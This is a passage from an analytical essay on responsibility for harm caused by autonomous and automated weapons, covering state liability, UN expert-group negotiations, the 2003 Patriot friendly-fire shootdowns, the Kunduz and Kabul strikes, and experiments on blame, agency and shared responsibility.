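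One objection to war torts is that commanders who now see civilian deaths as something to prevent might come to see them as an expense that the state has agreed to pay. An experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini illustrates this worry. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as something they could buy. Lateness stayed above its earlier level after the centres dropped the fine.

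The comparison has limits, since killing civilians is more serious than arriving late, and payment would not make an unlawful attack legal. States also often pay nothing now for lawful harm, so having to pay might encourage them to buy safer weapons. But richer states could more easily afford to accept the deaths, and a state might offer money quickly to avoid an inquiry. The objection therefore seems strongest against schemes in which payment replaces an investigation.

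### What states have agreed

The expert group on autonomous weapons adopted guiding principles in 2019 that are not legally binding. Under the second, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but it does not specify which humans. The fourth requires states to ensure accountability, including by operating new weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Under the principles, the duty therefore falls on states, which fulfil it through their commands, and individuals have no duties of their own.

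The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) affirms that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving autonomous weapons. This restates existing law and does not settle when a malfunction is a wrongful act.

The draft that the group considered in the summer of 2026 was more specific. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibited states from using autonomous weapons if they could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also required testing in realistic and varied conditions. A paragraph on human control included oversight by a "responsible chain of command" (Human Rights Watch, 2026), so states would again have had to act through their commands.

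The group shortened this text before adopting it in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Existing obligations still apply to all of these. The cuts matter for liability because a claimant needs traceable records to show what went wrong, and because much of the responsibility for an attack may lie with the weapon's designers.

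Some states wanted to limit the remaining text further. Before the adoption, Turkey said that "must" in the text referred only to obligations each state already had, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the text gives it no new duty to review weapons. Turkey also said that the text should not require states to share source code or training data, the kind of evidence the villagers' state would want. Russia later told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

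By September, 70 of the weapons convention's 128 parties, a majority, supported starting treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus. At the Review Conference in November, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the call for binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. The conference gave the experts a new two-year mandate that allows them to recommend whether the future instrument should be binding, A News reports. It therefore placed no new duties on individuals, commands or states.

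US policy places duties on individuals and offices within the Department of Defense. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. The directive is an internal policy, so a foreign state cannot claim compensation merely because an American officer ignored it.

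In the March 2026 talks, the American delegation reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" as an alternative to "human control". An officer might satisfy this wording by thinking carefully before launching a weapon that nobody could stop afterwards. Other delegations rejected the proposal as too weak.

### Compensation without change

Suppose the claim over the water tanker succeeds and the state pays $14 million. The families may be much better off, and someone has officially acknowledged that the strike was wrong. But the treasury pays, so the air force loses nothing. The commander still gets his next promotion and the next squadron to use the drone doesn't read the manual, so the next strike is no safer.

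International law partly addresses this problem. The other state can ask for assurances that the attack will not be repeated, and the state that carried out the strike must still train its soldiers and investigate serious violations. But that state largely decides how to fulfil an assurance. It could order every commander to sign for the manual's warnings, or send a diplomatic letter and change nothing in the squadron. A settlement may not require it to admit a breach.

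To connect the payment to the people who can prevent another strike, the state could take the money from the air force's budget or make the air force report publicly on what it has changed. Smith would similarly assign separate consequences to the contractor, the general and the lieutenant. International law permits such measures but rarely requires a particular one.

State liability also shows that a group can be held responsible for an attack it did not control. The villagers' state might win its claim precisely because nobody had adequate control over the drone. So anyone who argues that the attacking state's responsibility keeps such a weapon under meaningful human control must show that somebody used that responsibility to change how its armed forces prepare and launch attacks.

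## Evidence from past strikes and from experiments

The invented cases of the valley, the minibus and the water tanker show how responsibility could get lost among many people, but not whether sharing a decision makes each person less careful. Official investigations of real attacks offer some evidence about whether it does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul.

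Of these weapons, only the Patriot could attack without human approval. Crews flew the gunship from on board and the drone from the ground, so neither was autonomous. The two Afghan strikes are still relevant because an autonomous weapon would depend on a similar chain of people to supply its information and set its limits.

### The Tornado

The Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

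In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-seeking (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that automatically answers a "friend or foe" signal, but the Tornado did not answer. The battery fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

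According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. By this account there was a human in the loop. The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of them far from the person who fired:

| Factor | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have |
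| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent crews from attacking a friendly aircraft in self-defence |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic |
| The battery's identification codes | Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of codes that could have identified the Tornado |
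| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably a power failure, of which the aircrew did not know |
| Airspace planning | The return route did not take account of where the batteries were |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without a working transponder |

Some of these contributions were large. The board concluded that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited to fire. Several people could therefore have saved the two men, but they had no particular reason to act. For example, the navigator had checked the transponder's switches, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning.

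An individualist could ask who should have done better in each row of the table. The planners, at least, could have found out where the batteries were. But the published summary does not name anyone or assess anyone's fault. American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was facing charges or discipline at the time of the announcement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

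### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders wanted another check before the Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not attack until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala in Iraq reported an incoming missile, and the command centre marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which says the operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. There was no missile, and two interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

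The official summary, as the newspaper reported it, describes an order to launch. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire. Hawley attributes the false missile to radar interference. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected the F/A-18 and no missile.

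If Hawley is right, the Patriot acted as an autonomous weapon, because a human made it ready but nobody decided to attack. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to give people more control. The rule gave the tactical director the power to prevent the attack, but he did not understand what his order would do.

The two batteries' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking something harmless for a missile. The chance that both make the mistake is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but still 1 in 100 if the same interference always fools both. People who share a decision can likewise make each other more confident without adding any information.

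The consequences for the tactical director are unclear. A spokeswoman for US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand because the tactical director had not aborted the attack after launch. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

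### What changed after the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the war, and about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky. The board estimated that this created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would cause two shootdowns on average.

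The board also found that the main "friend or foe" system performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had properly repaired it. A battery could also be almost alone on the battlefield, though people tended to assume that the different air-defence systems shared their data.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalions and software that better identifies objects in the air. Hawley writes that crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 he wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened crews' training and still moved operators to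 other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, crews continued to make similar mistakes. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper but had failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### Kunduz

At about 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship began firing on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières). Its crew was supporting American special forces working with Afghan troops. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the crew and the ground force both believed the gunship was attacking an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital.

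Doctors Without Borders had given the hospital's coordinates to several US officials, and the military had correctly entered them in its database of places not to attack. But U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the crew did not have ready access to it during the attack. The hospital roughly matched the description of the target, and the crew could not readily see any medical symbol on it at night. The investigators also found poor communication and coordination between the aircraft and the ground, equipment failures, and fatigue.

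The attack lasted about half an hour. From about 2:19, the charity's staff told several US officials that the hospital was under attack, but at first it was unclear who was attacking it. The warning passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised that the gunship was attacking the hospital. He stopped the attack at about 2:38.

For those 19 minutes, some people in the American chain of command knew that the hospital was under attack, and others could stop the gunship. The people who knew did not realise that they had to reach this crew, and the crew did not know that it was firing at a hospital. This is the closest real counterpart to the valley case, and it supports premise 2 of the argument for collective responsibility better than premise 3. The information the American force needed was spread among its members, but the force could not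 use it until a message reached one commander. That commander then had enough knowledge and control to end the attack alone.

The investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) later counted 42, including 14 members of its staff. The investigators identified 16 service members, one of them a general, whose conduct might deserve punishment. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), their superiors suspended one officer from command and ordered that officer out of Afghanistan, sent seven people letters of reprimand, sent six to counselling and ordered two to retrain. Nobody faced criminal charges. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of the 16 had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed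 a war crime. Central Command explained that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. International tribunals, however, have also accepted recklessness as sufficient.

The Kunduz case shows that an armed force can identify individuals at fault even when many people contributed to an attack. The punishments seem light beside 42 deaths, though Central Command notes that a reprimand can limit an officer's career. Perhaps each of the 16 people punished was only slightly to blame, or perhaps their superiors were lenient with their own people. The published findings are not detailed enough to settle this. The three generals who led the investigation came from outside Afghanistan, but they belonged to the US armed forces, and Doctors Without Borders had called for an independent international inquiry.

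The military also gave more than 9,000 personnel extra training, checked the coordinates of medical facilities in Afghanistan and began loading the database of protected places into aircraft systems before take-off. It gave Doctors Without Borders a direct contact at its command centre. The preloaded database and the direct contact help information reach people who can act on it. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

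### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Kabul, a US drone crew fired a missile at a car in the courtyard of a house and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and the Americans expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and their drones followed one for about eight hours. People watching the video mistook the driver's ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who was among the dead, worked for an American aid organisation.

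Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, who had taken no part in the operation, reported on it that November. He found that errors in carrying out the strike had combined with breakdowns in communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. The errors were mainly in how people interpreted the video, how others decided on the strike, and how the two groups communicated.

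Said found no violation of the law and left any discipline to the commanders. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders, who had not recommended punishing anyone. The Pentagon's spokesman blamed a breakdown in process and denied that the deaths were due to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

As in Kabul, investigators blamed the Kunduz strike on honest mistakes and faulty procedures, but 16 people faced discipline over Kunduz and none over Kabul. Whether individuals have to answer for a shared mistake apparently depends on the commanders who review it as well as on how many people were involved.

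Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. He also recommended better sharing of information and better checks for civilians before a strike. In August 2022, Austin approved a wider plan to reduce civilian harm, which included a new centre for civilian protection. In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre.

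The first recommendation addresses false agreement, which also occurred near Karbala. Ten people who expect a bomber may be no better than one at noticing a child. An eleventh person who has to argue that the driver is innocent could be more useful, if the others have to answer the argument before they fire.

### Whom people blame

Investigators ask what caused an attack and whether anyone broke the rules, but members of the public may judge it differently. Danaher worries about a *retribution gap* because he predicts that people will want to punish somebody when a robot causes harm, even if nobody deserves it.

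Kneer and Christen tested part of this prediction with an online experiment based on Sparrow's bomber. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept the answers of 307, after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. Its pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was an experienced man called Woods for about half the participants, and an artificial intelligence system called EMEX2, "fully capable of taking its own decisions", for the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

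They considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, but held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible EMEX2 was than Woods | How much more responsible the general was with EMEX2 |
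|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. People seemed to move some responsibility from the pilot to the general without reducing the total. They did not move all of it, as the ratings for EMEX2 show. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Many participants evidently disagreed with the widely held view among philosophers that machines like this cannot be responsible.

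Kneer and Christen's participants held the general who sent EMEX2 more responsible than the general who sent Woods, the human pilot. This contradicts the paper's statement at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. The general was rated less responsible only in comparison with Woods himself. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a task to a machine rather than a person. They consider this consistent with their findings, but it seems to conflict with the higher ratings for the general who sent the machine. One possible explanation is that people can hold someone more responsible without wanting to punish them more.

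The experiment cannot test this explanation because participants were not asked about punishment. It therefore supports only part of Danaher's prediction. People still hold someone responsible, but we do not know whether they would want to punish that person. Participants also rated only the pilot and the general, so we cannot tell whether they would have held engineers responsible too, or preferred to blame the air force as a whole.

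The scenario also differs from most real mistakes, because EMEX2 commits a deliberate atrocity, while the people near Karbala thought they were stopping a missile. White's father, who had flown in combat, told The Washington Post, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible". One father's view proves little, but it suggests that people may want retribution less after an honest mistake.

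Even a perfect survey would not show who deserves blame. If most people blame the general, they may do so because he took an unjustifiable risk, or because he is the most prominent human in the story. The results are more useful as a warning that inquiries and juries may be too ready to blame a commander who did nothing wrong, or may assign part of the blame to a machine that cannot be responsible.

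### Giving orders and passing them on

The blame the public assigns may not match what people feel when they share a decision to cause harm. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has studied these feelings with colleagues in a series of experiments. Typically, participants can earn a few cents by giving another person a mildly painful electric shock.

Researchers often measure participants' *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling an outcome, without asking about it directly. Participants press a key, hear a tone a moment later and estimate the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. In a study published in 2016, participants gave longer estimates, and their brains responded less to the tone, when an experimenter ordered them to deliver a shock than when they chose freely.

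A 2022 study looked at chains of command. Participants sometimes delivered a shock themselves, sometimes ordered someone else to deliver it and sometimes only passed on an order. Brain scans showed less activity in regions associated with empathy when participants gave or passed on an order than when they delivered the shock. Activity in these regions did not differ between commanders and intermediaries. In a second experiment, commanders and intermediaries also had a similar sense of agency, whether a human or a robot carried out the order. One electrical response in the brain was stronger when a robot carried it out.

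These results support the idea that distance from a harmful act can weaken a person's response to it, even when that person made the decision. They do not suggest that robots make this worse. If anything, the problem for a commander is that someone else, human or machine, carries out the act.

But we should be careful in applying these results to war. Someone who estimates a longer delay is not necessarily careless, and a commander who feels less empathy might still check the target properly. The shocks were mild, and the victims had agreed to receive them. Nobody had to judge whether the victim was a lawful target, and investigators found that most of the mistakes in Kunduz and Kabul were made in that judgment.

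Caspar and her colleagues also tested military officer cadets in a 2020 study. Junior cadets showed a weak sense of agency whether they chose freely or obeyed an order, while more senior cadets showed a stronger one. Training officers to take responsibility may explain the difference. However, the study did not follow the same cadets over time, so those with a weaker sense of agency might have left before becoming senior.

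### Relying on advice

When a Patriot system is in automatic mode, its operator has to judge when to overrule the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a simpler version of this problem in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an artificial intelligence system, and could then change their answers.

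People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. How people used the advice also depended on their confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This agrees with Hawley's complaint about the Patriot. A short course may teach operators enough to trust a system but not enough to know when it is wrong. Hawley thinks a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with somebody at the controls.

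The participants, though, were ordinary adults answering questions on a screen. Their mistakes killed nobody, and no officer was waiting for their decisions. The experiment also tested how one person uses advice, not how several people share a decision. It can support a case for better training, but we cannot infer from it whether a second operator would have saved the Tornado.

### Does sharing responsibility weaken care?

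The best-known evidence that people do less when they share responsibility comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms until one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the 13 students who thought that only they could hear it, 11 went for help before the seizure ended, compared with four of the 13 who thought that four others were also listening.

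Responsibility was clearly diluted in this experiment, but the victim might not have been worse off. If five people each have a 4 in 13 chance of seeking help, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one seeks help is 1 − (9/13)⁵, or about 84 per cent. This is almost the same as the chance with a single listener, which was 11 in 13, or about 85 per cent.

Whether dilution matters in a strike therefore depends on how the people are connected. If any one of five officers can stop an attack, each can be much less careful than a single officer without making a mistake more likely. But if a warning has to pass through four people in turn, as in a long chain of command, slightly less care from each makes it much less likely to get through. If each has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on promptly, it gets through about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If each has an 80 per cent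 chance, this falls to about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

The strike investigations do not show that anybody took less care because others shared the responsibility. The Patriot crews followed their training, and the gunship's crew believed it had the right building. Missing information and misplaced trust explain most of what went wrong during the strikes, and one person acting alone on the same information might have made the same mistakes.

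The evidence of weakened care is stronger for the years before an attack. Many people knew from exercises that the "friend or foe" system worked badly, but it stayed that way until it contributed to deaths. Hawley's warnings about automatic mode had little effect for eleven years. We would expect this if everyone thought the problem was somebody else's to solve. But a shortage of money or other priorities could also explain it, and neither the Defense Science Board nor Hawley tried to separate these causes.

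On balance, the evidence suggests that sharing responsibility can make people less careful, especially when nobody has a specific duty to act and people cannot see what the others are doing. It does not show that sharing always has this effect, or that making one commander solely responsible would have prevented any of these deaths.

Armed forces investigate attacks that go wrong, but they rarely publish the data researchers would need to learn more. To tell whether larger teams make mistakes more or less often than smaller ones, researchers would also need to know about attacks that somebody stopped in time, and who stopped them. Detailed records of who knew what and when would help too. Even for the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

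Experiments could provide more of the missing evidence. Trained crews could make the same simulated decisions alone, in pairs and in longer chains, with and without software that selects targets. Some crews would share a general responsibility, while in others each member would have a named duty, such as looking for civilians or arguing against the strike. Researchers could count how many wrong targets each kind of crew attacked, instead of asking how responsible its members felt. They could also follow units for several years after an inquiry to see whether they change more when individuals face discipline, when the whole unit has to answer, or when engineers simply repair the equipment.
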